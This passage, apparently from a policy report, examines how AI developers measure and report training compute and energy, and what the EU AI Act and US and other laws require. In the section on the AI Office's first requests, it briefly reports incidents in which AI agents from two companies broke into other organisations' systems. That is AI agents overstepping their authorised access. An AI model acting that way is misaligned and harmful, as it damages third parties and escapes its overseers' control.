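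Development took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, excluding data generation. The 2026 paper compares this with about 50% for the earlier models, but in the 2025 figures development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. Development's share has therefore grown more than the 2026 paper suggests. Such a large share is unlikely to be unique to one laboratory. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for only 10% to 23% of research computing costs at three large AI companies.

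The environmental impact of producing a model includes development experiments as well as the final training runs, but someone comparing the efficiency of two training methods needs figures for the final runs alone. Patterson and colleagues also note that one set of experiments can improve many later models, so attributing all of its impact to the first model would overstate that model's share. Reporting development on a separate line avoids having to decide how to attribute it.

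Post-training should also be reported separately. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model comes in two versions, one that follows instructions and one that reasons at length before answering. After the stages they share, the instruction version took 5.7 MWh of further training and the reasoning version took 98 MWh, about 17 times as much. Generating attempts at problems for reinforcement learning used 87% of the 98 MWh. Even the reasoning version's total is small next to the 1,423 MWh used to pre-train the model, so leaving out post-training would matter far less than leaving out development.

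### Why FLOPs are a poor guide to energy

Patterson and colleagues show how far energy can vary when the number of operations stays the same. They compared ways of training one small translation model, which took 1.61 × 10^19 FLOPs each time:

| Chips and data centre | Energy |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 GPUs, average US data centre | 316 kWh |
| NVIDIA P100 GPUs, Google's Iowa data centre | 221 kWh |
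| Google TPU v2 chips, Google's Iowa data centre | 40 kWh |

Using a more efficient data center cut the energy by 30%. Switching to TPUs as well reduced it to an eighth of the original, mainly because the TPUs finished training in less than a quarter of the time.

Newer chips do more computation per unit of energy. At 50% utilisation, the Commission's example training run comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, twice GPT-3's total, but its estimated energy use is 426 MWh, a third of GPT-3's.

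Software settings can change the energy used for training even on identical machines. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on one server with eight H100 GPUs. When the server processed 4,096 images at a time instead of 512, training used a quarter of the energy, although the number of operations per image was the same. With the smaller batches, the GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, probably because they were waiting for data from memory. The server drew less power, 4.6 kW instead of 5.8 kW, but training took about 27 hours instead of five.

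Reinforcement learning has the same problem on a larger scale. In the Olmo 3 work, the chips that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for other chips to generate text. While waiting, they still drew 130 to 220 watts each, and a count of operations does not capture that energy.

A reader could convert FLOPs to energy if they also knew the chip type, the utilisation, the server's power and the PUE. The chip type and utilisation are needed only to turn FLOPs back into GPU-hours, which the developer could have reported directly.

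### Energy per prompt

A training run has a beginning and an end, and its chips usually do no other work during that time. Once a model is in use, the same machines process requests from many people at once, several models may work on a single reply, and spare machines are kept on hand for busy periods. If the developer has released the model openly, other companies may run it on hardware the developer can't observe.

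The energy a single prompt uses depends heavily on how many other people are using the model at the same time. In simulations for their 2025 paper, Morrison and colleagues sent 2,400 prompts to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on one H100 GPU. The GPU used 0.358 kWh for the whole set when one prompt arrived each second, but only 0.018 kWh, a twentieth as much, when all the prompts arrived together.

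Energy use also depends on the kind of prompt. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, cites an estimate of 0.42 watt-hours (Wh) for a short question to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the same research, the estimate for a long prompt to a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3 was above 33 Wh, nearly 80 times as much.

In August 2025, Google published measurements from the machines that run its Gemini assistant. Elsworth and colleagues recorded power at the servers' power supplies, included the supporting models that route and check prompts, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For a typical text prompt in May 2025, they calculated the result with a narrow and a wide boundary:

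| Part | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory | not counted | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines held in reserve | not counted | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other building overhead | not counted | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.10 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The wide figure is 2.4 times the narrow one, mostly because it includes more equipment. The narrow figure also counts less energy for the chips, because it uses only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres to imitate a laboratory benchmark.

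Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median prompt is one model's average energy per prompt. Google calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the figure for the model that served the median prompt. It did not measure individual prompts, so long and short prompts to the same model count equally. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give Google's total, because a few very demanding prompts can use a large share of the energy without moving the median.

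The same paper puts emissions at 0.03 g per prompt, using a market-based emission factor of 94 g per kWh. With the location-based factor of 345 g per kWh, they would be about 0.09 g per prompt.

Mistral AI's life-cycle analysis of its Large 2 model instead used location-based emissions and included the manufacture of the hardware, which Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on the study, describes as a significant share of the footprint. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Mistral AI, 2025) gives 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token reply. This is 38 times Google's figure, or about 12 times if both use location-based emissions. The remaining gap could come from the length of the replies, the size of the models or the efficiency of the machines. Mistral did not publish the energy use, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

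Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for its Large 2 model as a whole "after 18 months of usage", as of January 2025. It presents this as the footprint of training, but the wording appears to combine training and use. The dates are also puzzling, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before January 2025. The company describes the study as a first approximation and recommends that developers publish separate figures for the impact of training and of a single reply, but readers cannot separate training from use in its own total.

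## What must developers report under the EU AI Act, and who sees it?

Developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must record the compute, chip time, calendar time and energy used to train them. They do not have to publish any of these figures, and most reach the AI Office only if it asks.

### Which models the duties cover

The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOPs is a rule of thumb. The European Commission chose it because training a model with about a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes that much compute. It raised the threshold to this level after a consultation in spring 2025, because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits. A model above the threshold falls outside the rules if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, while a model below it is covered if, exceptionally, it does a wide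 range of tasks well.

The Act itself sets the 10^25 line and presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues used outside estimates to count eight models from seven developers above the line. The Commission can also move a model that is below the line into the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its criteria include the number of business users and registered end-users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

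Developers of openly released models below the upper tier do not have to keep the record. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. A licence that bans commercial use or requires special permission above a certain number of users does not qualify. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

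The exemption is based on the idea that open release already makes a model transparent, which is only partly true of training resources. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but the files do not show how many chips trained it or how much electricity they used. The open developers in the 2023 grading published most of these figures voluntarily.

| Model | Document compute, time and energy? | Notify the Commission of the FLOP total? |
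|---|---|---|
| Not general-purpose | No | No |
| General-purpose, openly released | No | No |
| General-purpose, released in any other way | Yes | No |
| Above 10^25 FLOPs, open or closed | Yes | Yes |

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, but it has to document only the modification. Often the company won't know how much compute the original used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOPs for an upper-tier model and a third of 10^23 for any other. For example, if the original took 10^26 FLOPs, a company that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before the duties applied. If the original developer kept the figure secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the limit would be ten times lower, at 3.3 × 10^24.

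### Notification, and how to contest the upper tier

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has passed 10^25 FLOPs or will pass it. Companies reserve chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep tracking compute during training and later development. The notification contains the FLOP total and an explanation of the estimate. The total is the only resource figure that developers must send without a request, and it may be a forecast.

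In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier. It has to show, for example with test results or forecasts from smaller models, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safety measures as a reason, because the developer must keep assessing and managing the risks those measures address.

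The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, so as those improve, the argument should become easier to win for a model just over the threshold.

### What the documentation contains

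Annex XI of the Act, *Technical documentation referred to in Article 53(1), point (a)*, lists what developers must document. Three items concern resources: the amount of computing used for training (for example, as a FLOP total), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A second part, for the upper tier, covers evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture but adds no resource items. A developer of a closed model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOPs therefore documents the same resource items as one whose model took a thousand times as much. The level of detail may differ, however, because the information must be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

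The units come from the Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Bommasani, who vice-chaired the group that drafted this chapter, was also an author of Stanford's 2023 proposal. The form has these resource fields:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
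| Training time | Wall-clock days and chip-days for each chip type, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under 1 month to over 6 months |
| Training compute | FLOPs, to at least two significant figures | FLOPs, to the order of magnitude |
| Training energy | MWh, to at least two significant figures | The same |
| Compute in use | FLOPs for a test task, to at least two significant figures | The same |
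| Methods | How the developer measured or estimated compute and energy; the test task and its hardware | The same |

Developers must also describe what period the training time covers, because definitions of when training starts and ends differ. Descriptions of methods are needed because the Commission has not adopted the delegated act that could set common methods.

The AI Office can compare a model's reported chip-days and FLOPs to check whether they are plausible. For example, the form's sample entries are 400,000 A100-days, 200,000 H100-days and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOPs, although they illustrate separate fields and do not describe a single run. At top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOPs in that time, so the implied utilisation is 86%. Because the chip-days have only one significant figure, the true value could be anywhere from 72% to 108%, but even 72%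 is above the usual 20% to 60%. An official who received these entries for one model should ask about them. The developer might answer that the H100s used 8-bit arithmetic, which would lower the utilisation to about 53%. The form has no separate field for the number format, so the developer would have to give it in the description of methods.

Developers do not have to state who operated the hardware, where it was located or what emissions the training caused, all of which appeared in Stanford's proposal. Without the location, a regulator cannot convert the megawatt-hours into emissions. The form also does not specify where to measure the energy or whether to include cooling and failed runs. These choices could more than double the energy figure for the Commission's 370,000-hour example. The developer has to explain these choices in the description of methods, which has a recommended length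 of 100 words.

For energy use after release, developers report the computation needed for a test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, instead of megawatt-hours. Oliver and Bommasani explain that the energy used in running a model depends on more than the model itself. For a language model, this field of the form mainly shows how many parameters are active for each token. A model with 70 billion active parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs for 100,000 tokens, however efficiently the company runs its data centres. The field is useful for mixture-of-experts models, because the form otherwise records only the total number of parameters. But the regulator can learn almost nothing from it about how much electricity the model consumes once customers are using it.

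### When a developer can enter "N/A" for energy

A developer can enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the figure because a compute or hardware provider has not supplied critical information. It must then state what type of information is missing, such as the power consumption of a cloud company's servers.

This exception should rarely apply. The developer has to give the AI Office its chip-days in any case, and Annex XI allows it to estimate energy use from the computing resources it used. The sample entry of 200,000 H100-days is 4.8 million GPU-hours, which would take about 5,500 MWh at the measured average of 0.96 kW per GPU and a PUE of 1.2. That figure could be fairly inaccurate, but the form allows estimates. The exception makes more sense for work on another company's machines, such as generating training data through a paid service, where the developer may not even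 know the type of chip.

The "N/A" option also has limited legal weight, because it appears in the code and not in Annex XI. According to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore ask a developer that knew its GPU-hours why it had not used them to estimate its energy use.

### Who can see the figures

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request from the AI Office must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The code limits requests to items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities must request information through the AI Office. They would mainly ask in order to check a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, that one company has built on another's model. They would seldom need the training energy figure for that, so they may rarely receive it.

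The coarser figures for national authorities give limited protection if an authority receives the whole form, because it can estimate training compute from the other fields. The invented model from the discussion of FLOP counting has 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion training tokens. Its test task of 100,000 tokens takes 4.0 × 10^16 FLOPs, from which an official can work out the number of active parameters. The official also receives the amount of training data to one significant figure. Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOPs for the training passes, while the compute field would contain only 10^24 or 10^25, depending on how the developer rounded.

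Firms that build products on the model receive none of the resource fields. They get items such as the hardware needed to run the model and a range for its number of parameters. They can request more information if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. A firm that wanted an energy figure for its own environmental report would struggle to argue that it needed the figure for either purpose.

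These firms can also complain to the European Commission about a developer's breach of Articles 53 to 55, through the channel described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel is little help with compute or energy, because the firms can't see those figures.

The public sees only the contact details that regulators and downstream firms use to request documentation. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of that documentation.

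### Dates, fines and the 2026 changes

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The later deadline also covers new versions that the same company builds on an old pre-training run, since they count as the same model. In late 2026, the AI Office therefore cannot yet require complete documentation for many widely used models.

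The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

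The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates models and fines developers. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When evaluating a model, the Commission can demand access to its source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The Commission generally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and steps in an investigation can extend this to ten.

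The powers of access are better suited to testing a finished model than to checking its training compute. Examining a model's parameters does not reveal how many failed runs came before it or how much electricity was used. To check these, the AI Office would rely on Article 91, which also allows it to request additional information such as cluster logs or invoices.

In July 2026, the EU also amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports that the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The package also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. None of these main changes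 affects the reporting of compute or energy. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 91 marks no amendments, and the August 2026 date for enforcement did not move.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports how Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

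The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

No publicly reported request or enforcement step has concerned compute or energy, but the texts of the requests are not public and may touch on compute indirectly. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for each tier and to have drafted the documentation, which would include FLOP estimates. The AI Office may also have received resource figures through informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". The public record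 suggests that the AI Office put security and copyright first, which is understandable after a summer of serious security incidents.

### How the final Act moved away from publication

In August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues also applied their classification of the Act's requirements to the Parliament's draft and their own proposal. The main differences for resource reporting were these:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Stanford, December 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
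|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | One | Two | Two |
| Main basis for the upper tier | None | Impact on the market | Training compute |
| Main audience for disclosures | The public | The public | Authorities and downstream firms |
| Maximum fine | 2% of turnover or €10 million | None specified | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The content of the disclosures was largely the same in all three, but the audience changed. In the final Act, the only duty specific to these models that requires publication is the summary of training data. The Act also left out Stanford's proposals to give independent auditors access and to let people outside the company report harm. It therefore gives outsiders neither the resource figures nor a right to inspect the model.

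### Confidential or public reporting?

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in anything they receive. The protection the resource figures need depends on which ones a competitor could combine. A FLOP total alone reveals little about method, because a small model trained on a lot of data can take as much compute as a large one trained on less. A competitor that also knew the chip-days could calculate utilisation, and so learn how well the company runs its cluster and roughly what the training cost. If it knew the number of parameters as well, it could estimate the amount of training data.

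A developer can notify the Commission before training begins, and publishing the notification then would tell competitors about a new model months in advance. That is a good reason to keep the notification confidential at first, but it mostly no longer applies once the model is on sale.

The security argument is weaker, because totals for compute, time and energy would do little to help someone steal or misuse a model. Security would be a good reason to withhold the exact location of a training cluster, but developers don't have to report that on the form.

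Confidential reporting can also produce better information. A company may explain its methods more fully to a regulator than to the public, and it risks a fine under the Act if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

Supporters of publication reply that very few people can check a confidential figure. Writer published its chip count, training days and FLOPs as well as its GPU-hours, so outsiders can see that the GPU-hours figure was probably half the true number. The AI Office could do the same calculation, but only after requesting the figures and finding someone to check them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Uuk also reports that in November, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute use.

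Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv reports that many have published only sparse summaries or none at all. A public duty therefore does not guarantee good information. It did let journalists see that summaries were missing, and the Commission then contacted the developers that had not published them. By contrast, nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can tell whether a developer has filled in the form for compute and energy.

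Comparing models is currently a less convincing reason to publish the figures, because the counting rules allow two correct FLOP totals for the same model and developers choose what to include in their energy figures. A ranking based on these figures could easily be wrong. Publishing the descriptions of methods too would let readers correct for some of the differences and identify the weakest estimates.

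Developers already use the form to prepare a coarser version of their compute and training time for national authorities, and publishing that version after release is a possible compromise. It would give competitors little they could not guess. Readers would learn roughly how large each run was, but not which developer trained more efficiently or whether a model near 10^25 FLOPs was above or below that threshold. The form has no coarser version of the energy figure, but the case for publishing the full figure after release is stronger for energy than for compute. Total energy reveals less about training methods than chip-days do, and customers and researchers need it to judge environmental impact.

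## What do laws and bills outside the EU require?

Outside the EU, most laws with a compute threshold use FLOPs only to decide which developers they cover. A developer has to know whether its model passed the threshold but doesn't have to report by how much. None of the measures that would have collected figures about large models is in force. President Trump revoked a US order on reporting, and California legislators removed a duty to publish each model's energy use from a bill that later stalled. California has since passed a law requiring energy reporting for data centres, which produces totals for buildings rather than models.

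### The 2023 US order and the draft Commerce rule

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would pass the biological threshold in three days but need almost eight years to pass the general one. Because the order counted integer operations, developers could not avoid it by training with integers. The EU's definition leaves open whether they could avoid its rules that way.

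The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, expressed as a speed.

The order's initial threshold for clusters was a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, which about 101,000 H100s reach in 16-bit arithmetic. If officials used the chips' 8-bit speed, half as many would reach it. At 40% utilisation, the 101,000 chips would perform 10^26 FLOPs in 29 days, so the government would have learned from the reports who could train a covered model within weeks. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill used the same figure to define a "covered data center".

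The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security drafted the detailed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which the Federal Register published on 11 September 2024. Companies would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter of training runs and cluster purchases above the thresholds. According to the entry of the same title in AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter.

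Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) lists the contents of the filings, which included who owned and held a model's weights (its trained parameters), how the company protected them, and how the model performed in structured tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know whether models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. Energy use has little bearing on these questions. Officials would have learned from a notice that a run was above 10^26 FLOPs, but they could not have determined from the threshold alone whether the total was 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times as much.

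Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the Commerce Department never finalised its rule. In 2026 he issued Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing. No federal rule requires developers to report training compute.

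### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two US states have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it closely tracks California's law in many respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

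Both state laws cover foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs is therefore in the EU's upper tier but isn't covered by either state law.

A company with annual revenue above $500 million then falls into a heavier tier, whose main extra duty is to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California defines such a risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York originally defined the heavier tier by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties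 to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million and a repeat violation up to $3 million.

A company can exceed the compute threshold without meeting the revenue test. Performing 10^26 FLOPs takes about 69 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. A well-funded start-up could pay this with investors' money before it had many customers.

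Neither state requires a developer to disclose its FLOP total, chip count, training time or energy use. In California, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a covered model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the report's basic contents are the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The firm contrasts this with the EU, where similar disclosures go to regulators. The EU disclosures include resource figures, but these are not published.

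If a developer publishes the California report because the law requires it, readers can infer that the model took more than 10^26 FLOPs to train. They can infer nothing from a missing report, because the developer initially decides whether its model is above the threshold, and outsiders cannot see the calculation.

### Frontier-model bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*) uses the same threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section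 Summary* (2026). As in the EU, a developer would therefore have to keep a running total after release.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares a revised version of the bill with two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. An evaluator inside a company could look at training logs and electricity readings, but such access is not a regular duty to report them, and the figures would not be comparable unless the regulator also specified what to count.

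Congress could also displace the state laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. This would change little for the disclosure of training resources, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require developers to report them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on frontier models that centres on publishing safety frameworks, which helps explain why legislators keep a FLOP threshold but don't require reporting on training resources.

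### South Korea and other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of cumulative training compute, along with other criteria. Developers of systems that meet the threshold and the other criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how they did so. A developer may well have to show the ministry its compute estimate to settle whether these duties apply. The Act has no separate duty to report the hardware or energy used for a model.

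Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act and China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services have no compute threshold. Neither requires developers to publish how much energy they used to train a model.

### AB 222 and the energy used for each model

The clearest attempt outside the EU to obtain an energy figure for each model was California's AB 222, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in January 2025. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 222* (2025) describes the April version. It covered models developed with more than 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Before using such a model commercially or offering it to others, the developer would have had to calculate two figures and publish them on its website:

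- the total energy used to develop the model, in megawatt-hours
- the percentage of that energy generated in California

The figures had to stay online, free and understandable, for as long as the model was in use. The committee then proposed to add energy use after release. The resulting duty, shown in GovBuddy's *AB 222* (2025), was to estimate each year, from February 2027, the energy the developer had used to operate the model in the previous calendar year. The duty covered only the developer's own use, so the total for an openly released model would have omitted the energy used by every other company running it.

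AB 222 would have made public roughly the same energy figure that the EU's form collects in confidence. A training run of 10^25 FLOPs on H100s at 40% utilisation would use about 8 GWh, assuming the measured average of 0.96 kW per GPU and a PUE of 1.2. But the bill would have required developers to disclose the energy "used to develop" a model without defining development. Olmo 3's final training runs used 1.9 GWh of the project's 12.3 GWh total, so a developer in the same position could have justified reporting either figure or something in between.

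No meter can trace a data centre's electricity back to one state, so the developer would have had to choose between location-based and market-based accounting to calculate the California percentage.

The committee's analysis shows why legislators wanted measured figures. It relies on an investment firm's estimate that training GPT-4 took 50 GWh and describes this as 50 times GPT-3's consumption. Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's training energy at 1,287 MWh, which would make the ratio about 39.

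Business groups opposed the bill, and the committee saw whether a company's energy use is a trade secret as a major question. The Assembly still passed the bill by 57 votes to 18. Senate amendments on 7 July 2025 removed both duties for models. The amended bill would only have required data centre owners to submit their PUE twice a year, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 222* (2025).

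A business coalition that still opposed the bill conceded that PUE raises fewer concerns about trade secrets, security and privacy. It also argued, citing a Virginia legislative study, that PUE does not show a data centre's overall efficiency. Both points are right, but a 10 MW site and a 500 MW site could both have a PUE of 1.2, so the ratio reveals little and is of little use for estimating a model's energy use.

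The Senate Appropriations Committee held California's AB 222 on 29 August 2025, and the bill never reached a final vote (LegiScan, *CA AB222*, 2025). Measures often stall quietly in the committee's "suspense file", according to CalMatters (2025). In the same period, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on reporting data centres' water use, writing that he was reluctant to impose requirements without understanding their full effect on businesses and consumers.

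### The federal bill moves from models to buildings

Senator Edward Markey's Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act has had two versions. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (2024) contains the first, which would have created a voluntary system for companies that develop or operate AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, would have written guidelines for calculating energy and water use, pollution and electronic waste over a model's whole life. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have done a study within two years. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

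Markey and Representative Don Beyer reintroduced the bill on 9 June 2026, this time with mandatory reports. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would require operators of AI data centres above 50 MW to report to the EPA each year. The EPA would write guidelines on electricity use and sources, power usage effectiveness (PUE), performance per watt, water, pollution and "carbon intensity per task". It would publish the reports as far as practicable, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

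The 2026 version of the bill made reporting compulsory but shifted it from models to data centres. A developer that rented its chips could have reported on its own model under the 2024 version. The duty now falls on the data centre's operator, who may not know which model a tenant is training. Carbon intensity per task is the closest measure to a model-level figure, but the bill does not define a task. It could mean a whole training run or the answer to one question, and a data centre that runs many models could average across all of them.

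Under S. 4727, the EPA must first seek corrective action, and it may fine an operator only if the operator has submitted no report six months after the deadline. An operator that submitted a poor report on time would face only corrective action. These terms are milder than the announcement of the bill suggests, which mentions fines for operators that fail to comply (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The bill has gone to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate.

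### Can data-centre figures be tied to a model?

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2026 with AB 1577, which covers data centres of at least 10 MW and leaves out models altogether. Newsom signed it on 21 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), operators must report to the California Energy Commission at least once a year, normally with separate figures for each month. The figures include:

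- total energy consumption, in kilowatt-hours
- PUE
- maximum electrical load
- the installed electrical capacity of the computing equipment
- electricity generated on site, and the fuel used

This set is much better than the single ratio in the last version of AB 222, because the Commission can divide total energy by PUE to get the energy used by the computing equipment. For example, if a site used 100 GWh at a PUE of 1.25, the equipment used 80 GWh.

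The Commission must publish the data in anonymised and aggregated form, and neither it nor local agencies may disclose information that reveals a particular customer's energy consumption. California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1577* (2026) already listed limits on disclosure among the bill's main provisions in June. The law exempts publicly funded research facilities. It requires applicants for certain planning permits to estimate a new data centre's annual energy consumption, but that is a forecast for the building.

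A site just under the 10 MW threshold could also train a model in the EU's upper tier without reporting anything under AB 1577. With a PUE of 1.2, a 10 MW site can hold roughly 6,500 to 8,700 H100s, depending on whether the estimate uses the servers' rated or measured power. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach the EU's upper-tier threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in 33 to 44 days.

At larger sites, a single training run accounts for a small share of the total energy use. A 50 MW data centre at full load uses 438 GWh a year, and the 8 GWh for a run of 10^25 FLOPs is under 2% of that. Monthly figures make a run easier to identify, but operators may also use the same site to answer customers' prompts, run experiments or serve other tenants. AB 1577 does not require operators to name the models or report the share of energy that each used, so the Energy Commission could match its data to a model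 only if one company occupied the whole site and separately disclosed the dates of the run.

Other proposals have the same gap. S. 4213, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would have operators report each year to the state on every data centre with a peak demand of at least 25 MW. Similar text from Congress would allow only anonymised and aggregated information in reports to federal agencies, which would publish total energy and water use by region. Regional totals are useful for planning power lines, but they cannot show which company trained a model efficiently.

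States are also collecting information through audits and permits. According to Pillsbury, a Texas review covers data centres' electricity supply and demand, cooling, incentives and ownership. In July 2026, New York Governor Hochul paused some environmental permits for very large data centres while the state prepares an impact statement and new rules. The legislature has also passed a Responsible Data Center Development Act, which she had not signed when Pillsbury wrote. These measures concern sites and their effects on the grid and local communities, so none produces an energy figure for a particular model.

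### The rules compared

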